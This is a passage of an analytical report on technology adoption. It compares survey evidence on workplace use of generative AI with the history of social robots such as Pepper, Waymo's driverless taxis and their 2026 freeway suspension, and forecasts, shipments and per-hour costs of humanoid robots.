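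Another survey suggests that help from AI often saves no time. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* covers 1,106 employed adults. They saved time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those in which it did most or all. They used two thirds of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits. People can report how much they edited without imagining how long the work would have taken without AI, as they must when estimating time saved, but some may have accepted output they should have checked.

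*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It pools four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 employed respondents. Workers were shown the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. Usage did not exceed 70% for any single task.

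The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Accounting for who the worker is raises this to 44%. Two people doing almost the same work often differ in whether they use AI, and age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference.

Bick and colleagues also tested exposure scores against actual use. The best score explained 53% of the variation between occupations. The largest overestimate was for receptionists and information clerks. Their exposure implied that 54% would use generative AI, but only 7.6% did. SoftBank once hoped Pepper would take over receptionists' work, so it is striking that current AI has made so little progress there. The largest underestimate was for construction equipment operators, 61% of whom reported using generative AI. Some of these occupation figures may rest on small samples, which could explain both errors.

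Use varies even more between countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in an international report on AI safety that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. They put use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in exposure are far too small to explain that gap. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) rate Luxembourg, the most exposed of 141 countries, only 2.6 times as exposed as Burundi, the least. But Appel and colleagues found that use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

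### How many people keep using it

A rising share of users shows that more people are starting than stopping, but not how many stop. The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year. That could mean that 7.3% of firms started using AI and none stopped, or that 11.6% started and a quarter of the original users stopped. The Bureau could check which is closer to the truth by counting how many firms using AI were still using it 12 weeks later, since it questions the same firms four or five times a year.

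The totals imply that a large share of generative AI users keep using it or come back to it. In home trials of social robots, novelty wore off within about two months. If every worker likewise gave up generative AI for good after two months, another 39% of workers would have to start every two months to keep weekly use at 39%, and the country would run out of new users in about five months. Weekly use has instead grown for almost two years.

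Ramp's figure is also better evidence of continued use than sales are, because a business that stops paying drops out of the count the next month. The same data distinguish use of AI from use of a particular product. OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off after most of 2025, while Anthropic's grew until it was the largest. A business that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic has abandoned a product but is still using AI, much as households kept buying robot vacuums while iRobot went bankrupt.

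Bick and colleagues find signs that people use AI for more things as they gain experience. People who already used it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of the 4.7 tasks the average worker performs. But this comparison covers only current users, so it leaves out anyone who tried AI six months ago and gave it up, as in the Karotz trial. A second test partly avoids this problem by using workers whose other tasks are ones for which most people use AI. When the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rises by ten points, the chance that they use it for a given task rises by about five points. This suggests that learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to try it on the next.

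### Effects on output and jobs

If workers used all the time AI saves them to do more work, output per hour would already be about 2% higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than the share of working time American workers say it already saves them.

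One explanation is that workers keep the saved time for themselves or spend it on work that doesn't add to sales. They may also overestimate how much time they save. And managers could easily miss a saving of 52 minutes a week, especially if they use AI as little as these executives, who average 1.5 hours a week.

Firms report few effects on jobs either. Tabarrok compares answers to a Census question about how AI had changed a business's total employment over the past six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, although far more firms were using AI by then. Bonney and colleagues add that firms using AI in more of their functions are more likely to report job cuts. These firms also tend to be doing better commercially, but that may be because successful firms have more money to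 spend on AI.

Esposito and Zhang looked for effects in records of hiring and job losses up to the first quarter of 2026, which don't depend on managers' opinions. Industries more exposed to language models showed no different pattern from the rest. Their model predicts this result if AI is spreading slowly, but they point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls at all. In the model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a percent before they recover. By that estimate, the speed of adoption matters a great deal to workers, even if the technology ends up equally useful.

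### Generative AI and social robots compared

| Feature | Social robots | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying it | $899 for Jibo, over a million yen for Pepper | Often nothing |
| Hardware | A new machine for the home or shop | A phone or computer people already have |
| Improvement | Slow, and it could stop if the maker closed | New models reach existing users through the same service |
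| Range of uses | Mainly greeting, company and simple requests | Writing, data analysis, programming, legal research and much else |
| Continued use | Mostly lost within months in home trials; 4 of 27 firms planned to renew Pepper | 39% of American workers used it in the past week |

Appel and colleagues attribute the speed of AI adoption to the factors in the first few rows of this table. AI runs on computers and networks that people already have, they can use it by typing or speaking, and it keeps getting better. But people who try AI for free can also easily stop using it. A household that had paid for Jibo had a reason to keep trying, while someone disappointed by a chatbot can just close the window. Counts of people who have ever used AI are therefore even less informative about continued use than robot sales were.

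Steady improvement can also hide a novelty effect. Pepper's customers had much the same robot for three years, long enough for the novelty to wear off. AI companies release new models every few months, and each one gives lapsed users a reason to come back. If improvement slowed, some of that use might fade, though this is less likely among people whose work depends on AI than among those who mainly enjoy seeing what it can do.

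The analogy with social robots fails mainly because chatbots have many more uses. A robot greeter that didn't help with greeting had no other use, but an accountant who finds a chatbot poor at checking invoices may still use it to write letters. Pepper's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether people will keep using general-purpose chatbots, and the survey data already suggest that they will.

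The comparison with social robots may hold better for systems that firms build for one purpose, such as an AI agent that handles customer complaints. These have a setup cost, need access to the firm's records and are judged on a single job. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through customers' own software involved automating tasks, compared with about half of use in the chat app. They expect that some firms will need to do costly work on their data before AI can handle complex jobs. A firm might easily install such a system because competitors have one, find that staff still have to check everything, and let the contract lapse, much as Pepper's customers did. Most firms aren't close to depending on AI yet. Among those using it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, according to Bonney and colleagues. Ramp's data would miss many of these failures, because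 a firm that drops its complaints agent but keeps a few chatbot subscriptions still counts as an adopter.

### The dispute over speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the best-known argument for slow adoption. A system that works most of the time can impress people in a demonstration, but a firm that has to check every answer saves little. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulators and insurers will want evidence that takes years to collect. The biggest gains also require firms to reorganise, as factory owners had to do before electric motors made them more productive. Better models shorten some of these delays, but the rest depend on how fast people and institutions can change.

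The task data fit parts of this argument. Bick and colleagues find that 4.9% of the workers who prescribe treatments use generative AI to do so, compared with the 25.5% predicted from the task's exposure to AI. Workers also use it much less than predicted to order medical tests and check documents for compliance. The researchers suggest regulation, privacy and liability as possible reasons.

Critics answer that AI, unlike electric motors, can help with its own installation. An AI agent can read a firm's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases, and test the result, whereas a motor couldn't redesign a factory. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this idea, that AI may take over the role of the skilled workers who figured out how to use past technologies well. Critics also point to the speed of AI adoption, which Appel and colleagues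 call "unprecedented".

The argument about agents is strong where the obstacle is technical work, which agents are quickly getting better at, but weaker where the obstacle is permission. At the refugee charity in Britain, the robot could not enroll people in English courses because staff were wary and colleges did not cooperate. A better programmer would not have changed their minds, although a system with a long record of reliable work might have.

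The figures on uptake are less conclusive than critics suggest, since both sides can cite the same survey. Critics can cite the 45% of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the 6.3% of working hours spent using it. Hours are the better measure for this dispute, because a person can start using AI without their employer changing anything, but using it for a large share of their working time would be hard without some reorganisation.

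Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that would require people with long timelines to revise their assumptions: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Critics would probably accept both as evidence of fast change. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that both had happened and still expect hospitals and insurers to take decades to adopt AI, because both mainly test what AI can do inside the companies most eager to use it. They would find it much harder to explain a jump in AI's share of working hours in medicine or insurance within two or three years. If that share kept rising by about one point a year even after agents could do weeks of work alone, the critics would have trouble explaining why.

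Data from the next two years could start to separate these views. If the share of assisted hours keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 9% by mid-2028. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 10 or 11%, which a survey could barely distinguish from 9%. But if agents remove most of the work of installing AI, growth should be much faster than in either case. A share that doubled every year would reach 25% by mid-2028.

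## Driverless taxis and humanoid robots

AI that drives a car or moves a robot spreads more slowly than a chatbot, because a company has to build every copy and a mistake can injure somebody. Driverless taxis arrived years behind schedule. Humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, are selling in record numbers. Most perform, greet visitors or help researchers, and it is too early to say whether they will take over much physical work.

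### How long driverless taxis took

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google announced in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone in a Google car through Austin, Texas. The project became Waymo, which opened a paid driverless service to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020.

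Paid driverless service therefore began 25 years after the 1995 demonstration, ten years after the 2010 one and five years after the Austin ride. The five-year lag is the fairest for a forecaster to use, because the Austin ride was the first of the three to show what Waymo later sold. In the two earlier demonstrations, a person in the car could step in when it failed.

Executives expected much faster progress. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2018 Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. A year later Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Waymo now gives about 71,000 rides a day, about 7% of the number it planned for in 2018.

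Much of the time spent developing driverless taxis went into handling rare situations. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a car meets a closed construction lane once in 10,000 miles and handles it wrongly one time in 100. A 100-mile demonstration would have a 99.99% chance of going without that mistake, but a fleet driving three million miles a week would make it three times a week on average. Engineers have to find many such situations and correct how the car handles them, and they discover some only after a great deal of driving.

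Companies also need permission. California requires one permit to run cars without a driver and another to charge passengers. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that federal regulators recently sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certifies that its Cybercab taxi meets safety standards. Cost slows the rollout further. Copying the software is almost free, but each new city needs cars, depots and support staff, so Waymo has expanded one city at a time.

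### Waymo's rides and safety record

Sataua (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The weekly count had passed 250,000 by April 2025, so it took at most 19 months to double. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, an average of about 38,000 rides a week in each.

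Rides are much better evidence of adoption than robot sales, because passengers choose the service again each time they ride. If nobody rode twice, Waymo would need 26 million new passengers a year to provide as many rides as it does. The number of rides doesn't show whether fares cover the cost of the service, though.

Waymo reports from its own analysis that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that the software and cars keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the present system. Waymo has also driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths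 in 270 million miles.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's freeway operations on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" despite the company's good average record. Waymo had opened the service to passengers in the state only in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reports no collisions or injuries in these incidents, paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them after the state's decision.

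The suspension of Waymo's freeway rides was the second pause of the year. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) traces the first to similar incidents on 18 May, after which Waymo made corrections that evidently weren't enough. The regulator acted on one repeated mistake rather than the crash rate, so a forecaster who knew only that the cars crash less than human drivers would not have predicted the suspension.

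### Why the missed dates didn't mean "never"

Several promises about driverless cars had already been broken by 2019, and company failures followed. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024. Judged by these companies, driverless taxis were failing, but Alphabet, Google's parent, could afford to keep going, as Sony could with Aibo.

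The public couldn't buy a driverless ride before 2020, so the sceptic would have been wrong to take low use as evidence of low demand. People were already paying human drivers for the same trip. Pepper's problem was weak demand, since SoftBank had robots in stock and customers who planned to leave. The waiting time for driverless taxis in p × G(t), the correction for technologies that never spread, should therefore start in 2020.

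Supply is still the main limit for Waymo's rivals. Tesla started using the Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and by the end of that month its robotaxis had covered a total of nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres (about two million miles), according to 苏. That is less than 1% of Waymo's total in June.

### Forecasts and shipments of humanoid robots

Forecasters are again publishing large numbers for robots, as they did from 2015 to 2017. Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* that RBC Capital Markets, a bank, projects a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050. An addressable market is what sellers would earn if every suitable customer bought, so this figure doesn't account for the ceiling on adoption.

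The nearer-term forecasts are easier to check. Fortune (2026) reports one from the bank Morgan Stanley and one from the research firm Omdia. Counterpoint Research (2026) and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) give others.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, in Fortune | June 2026 | About 28,000 sold in China in 2026 |
| Counterpoint Research | August 2026 | Over 50,000 shipped worldwide in 2026 |
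| IDC | April 2026 | Over 510,000 a year by 2030 |
| Omdia, in Fortune | June 2026 | Possibly over 1 million a year by the early 2030s |

Counterpoint has since counted more than 38,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast for the year will be met if another 12,000 ship in the last quarter, fewer than the 16,000 shipped in the third. Morgan Stanley's number was probably too low, since Chinese makers account for most of the world total and sell many of their robots in China.

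Counts of humanoid robots already shipped vary almost as much as the forecasts. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports IDC's count for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts, and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives the highest count.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
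| Omdia, in Ngo | about 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global, in ChinaTechNews | – | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC, in IDC and Gasgoo | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only, in ChinaTechNews | – | over 30,000 |
| Head of a Chinese industry body, China only, in 廖 | – | over 40,000 |

A dash marks a figure with no firm source. The highest count for the half-year is more than twice the lowest, even though it doesn't cover the whole world. Many of these estimates rely on what the makers report. All of them show growth, but as with the older forecasts, whether the forecast of 50,000 is judged correct will depend on whose count is used.

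### Who buys them

IDC estimates that more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. Counterpoint finds that uses had shifted somewhat by the first half of 2026. Entertainment, data production and research still accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and service and guidance for 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

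TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a very different split, with over 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. Both splits could be right if "commercial" includes robots that dance in shopping centres.

"Data production" means using robots to record movements that will train other robots. It brought in 22% of humanoid revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Companies that buy humanoids for this purpose are investing in a market they expect to exist later. If factories and homes don't buy humanoids too, these orders could quickly stop.

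Most of the increase in global humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came from parks, shops and public venues, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTech, another leading maker, has a new series of robots for reception and guidance, the work SoftBank once gave Pepper.

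### NEO, Optimus and the Chinese makers

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the best-known humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to put it in American homes by the end of 2026, according to Mielnik (2026) in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. Human operators steer it at first. In July, 1X presented new hands for NEO that can sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026) noted in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026) still described it as a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

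Tesla has begun early production of Optimus on a line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million robots a year. Musk told investors in October 2026 that reaching that rate would take at least another year and that customers outside Tesla would get their first robots around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The robot's hands, AI and durability all need work. Musk warned against expecting large-scale sales in 2027, and Tesla has published no output, order or revenue figures for the robot (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

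Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its own robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". A statistician could count all of them as installed before any outside customer had one. This may already have happened on a smaller scale. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives Tesla nearly 5% of the year's installations, or about 800 robots, while Omdia counted a few hundred shipments at most.

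The Chinese makers ship far more humanoids. AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's count and over 8,600 by IDC's. One of its executives says that more than 1,000 of the more than 20,000 robots it has sold are working in factories. UBTech, which concentrates on car and electronics factories, sold 921 full-size humanoids in the same period.

Unitree is making money, while Jibo and Anki never did so for long enough to survive. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Unitree's profit at 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue includes robot dogs, and customers for its humanoids mostly buy small fleets for research, education and entertainment. Laboratories that study humanoids need them, so a steady business selling to laboratories is quite plausible even if no household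 ever wants one.

Investors have become more cautious. Funding for the Chinese sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics. As with Kuri, the drop is better evidence of investors' expectations than of customer demand.

### SoftBank's return and the Japanese survey

SoftBank is trying again, this time with robots that lift and carry. The Information reports that Masayoshi Son discussed buying Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move boxes in warehouses, for at least $900 million. According to ITBear's *孙正义放话：软银机器人量产在即，2026年拟收购ABB业务争世界第一*, Son told shareholders in June 2026 that SoftBank had begun mass production of a robot and planned to complete its purchase of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial arms, that year. The article's only stated source is "the internet", so the production claim needs a better one. The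 change of direction is sensible even if that claim is wrong, because a warehouse manager can measure a robot's work by counting the boxes it moves.

Japanese firms seem interested, but few have bought anything. Aaj TV's *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026) carries a Reuters report on a survey from May 2026. The headline figure combines three very different answers:

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of firms |
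|---|---|---|
| Already using AI robots | 4% | 9 |
| Planning to | 5% | 11 |
| Considering it | 25% | 55 |
| No plans | 66% | 145 |

Nearly three quarters of the "one in three" firms were only considering using AI robots, which requires no commitment. With 220 replies, the 95% confidence interval for actual use is about 2% to 8%. Another 272 firms didn't answer, and firms with no interest in robots may have been less likely to reply. The survey also covered every kind of AI robot, not just humanoids.

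Among firms at least considering robots, 71% wanted them for manufacturing and only 11% for serving customers, which is a much better set of uses than Pepper had.

### What an hour of work costs

The record of social robots suggests that forecasters should first ask whether customers buy again. No leading maker of humanoids is known to publish a repeat-order or renewal rate, and most customers haven't had time to decide whether to reorder or renew. According to Counterpoint's figures, about 70% of the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 were shipped in 2026. Pepper's sales also looked healthy at a similarly early stage, well before Nikkei's renewal survey.

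Buyers also need to know how much of the work a person is doing remotely. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the makers' own robot videos in October. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was acting by itself, one was partly labelled, and five did not indicate whether the robot was acting by itself. The tenth had no captions to check. Waymo also has remote staff, but they step in when a car runs into trouble. If an operator steers a robot through every task, a person is still doing the work from another location.

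This help can cost more than the robot:

**cost per hour = (monthly fee + operator's hours × operator's wage) / hours the robot works**

NEO's fee is $499. Suppose that it works 60 hours a month, takes twice as long as a person to do the same work, and has operators who earn $15 an hour.

| Share of the time an operator steers | Cost per hour the robot works | Cost of what a person does in an hour |
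|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23.32 | $46.63 |
| 50% | $15.82 | $31.63 |
| 10% | $9.82 | $19.63 |
| 0% | $8.32 | $16.63 |

If a human cleaner charges $30 an hour, the robot is worth hiring only when an operator steers it less than about 45% of the time. If 1X pays the operators out of the subscription, full-time steering would cost the company $900 a month for a customer who pays $499, so it would have to ration the hours or improve the software quickly.

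In a factory, durability matters more. UBTech's half-year revenue from full-size humanoids, including services, was about 641,000 yuan ($96,000) per robot. At that price, a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $4.80 an hour, before electricity and repairs. One that wore out after a month would cost $288 an hour. Musk has said Tesla still has to make sure its robots don't wear out that quickly.

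Even if a humanoid costs little per hour, it has to be a better choice than the alternatives. A factory can often buy an ordinary industrial arm or a conveyor, and a household can combine a robot vacuum with a weekly cleaner. A business can still greet visitors with a tablet on a stand. Humanoids make most sense where tasks change often and the building was laid out for people, because the owner would have to redesign the workplace to use other machines.

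### The case that this time differs

Optimists rightly point out that Pepper followed lines and gestures that programmers wrote in advance, whereas newer robots use learned control. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so engineers can teach a robot a new task with examples instead of writing code for every step. Counterpoint reports that a robot from Galbot, another Chinese maker, adapted rapidly in a successful test on production lines at the battery maker CATL. If learned control works generally, one machine could do hundreds of jobs, which would give humanoids the advantage that chatbots have over Pepper.

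Hardware prices have also fallen. Unitree's humanoids start at $4,900, about half of what a household paid for Pepper over three years, and its G1 costs $13,500. Robots that move boxes or sort parts do work that employers already pay for, just as Waymo's taxis provide rides that passengers already pay for.

The price argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the cheapest robots are not designed for practical work. Counterpoint says affordable models such as Bumi, priced under $1,600, are built for emotional interaction and mobility, not for industrial or service tasks. Bumi is therefore more like the social robot Jibo than a factory robot. One Chinese firm sells a lifelike humanoid that it promises will be "always loyal", according to Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026).

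The argument from learned control is the strongest, but learned control has to handle the same kind of rare situations that delayed driverless cars. A humanoid can stop and wait when its software fails to interpret a situation, which a car on a freeway often can't do safely. But household work is harder in another way, because the robot has to pick up objects such as wet glasses rather than just avoid touching things, as a car does.

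### Results to watch for

Counterpoint predicted in January 2026 that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing accounted for 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. When the 2027 figures come out in early 2028, a share above half would support the optimists, even if it fell short of the forecast. A share still near 20% would suggest that humanoids sell mainly as a spectacle and a research tool.

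In 2026, 9% of the Japanese firms Reuters surveyed were using or planning to use AI robots, so at least 9% should be using them if Reuters asks the same question in May 2028. With a sample of 220, a rise in use from 4% to 9% is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

The test for home robots comes at the end of 2027, a year after the first NEO deliveries are due. Adoption would look late rather than doomed if more than half of the first subscribers were still paying the full fee and operators were steering for less than a tenth of the robots' working time. Both thresholds are judgement calls. 1X will have both numbers in its billing and operating records, and a strong reason to publish them if they are good.
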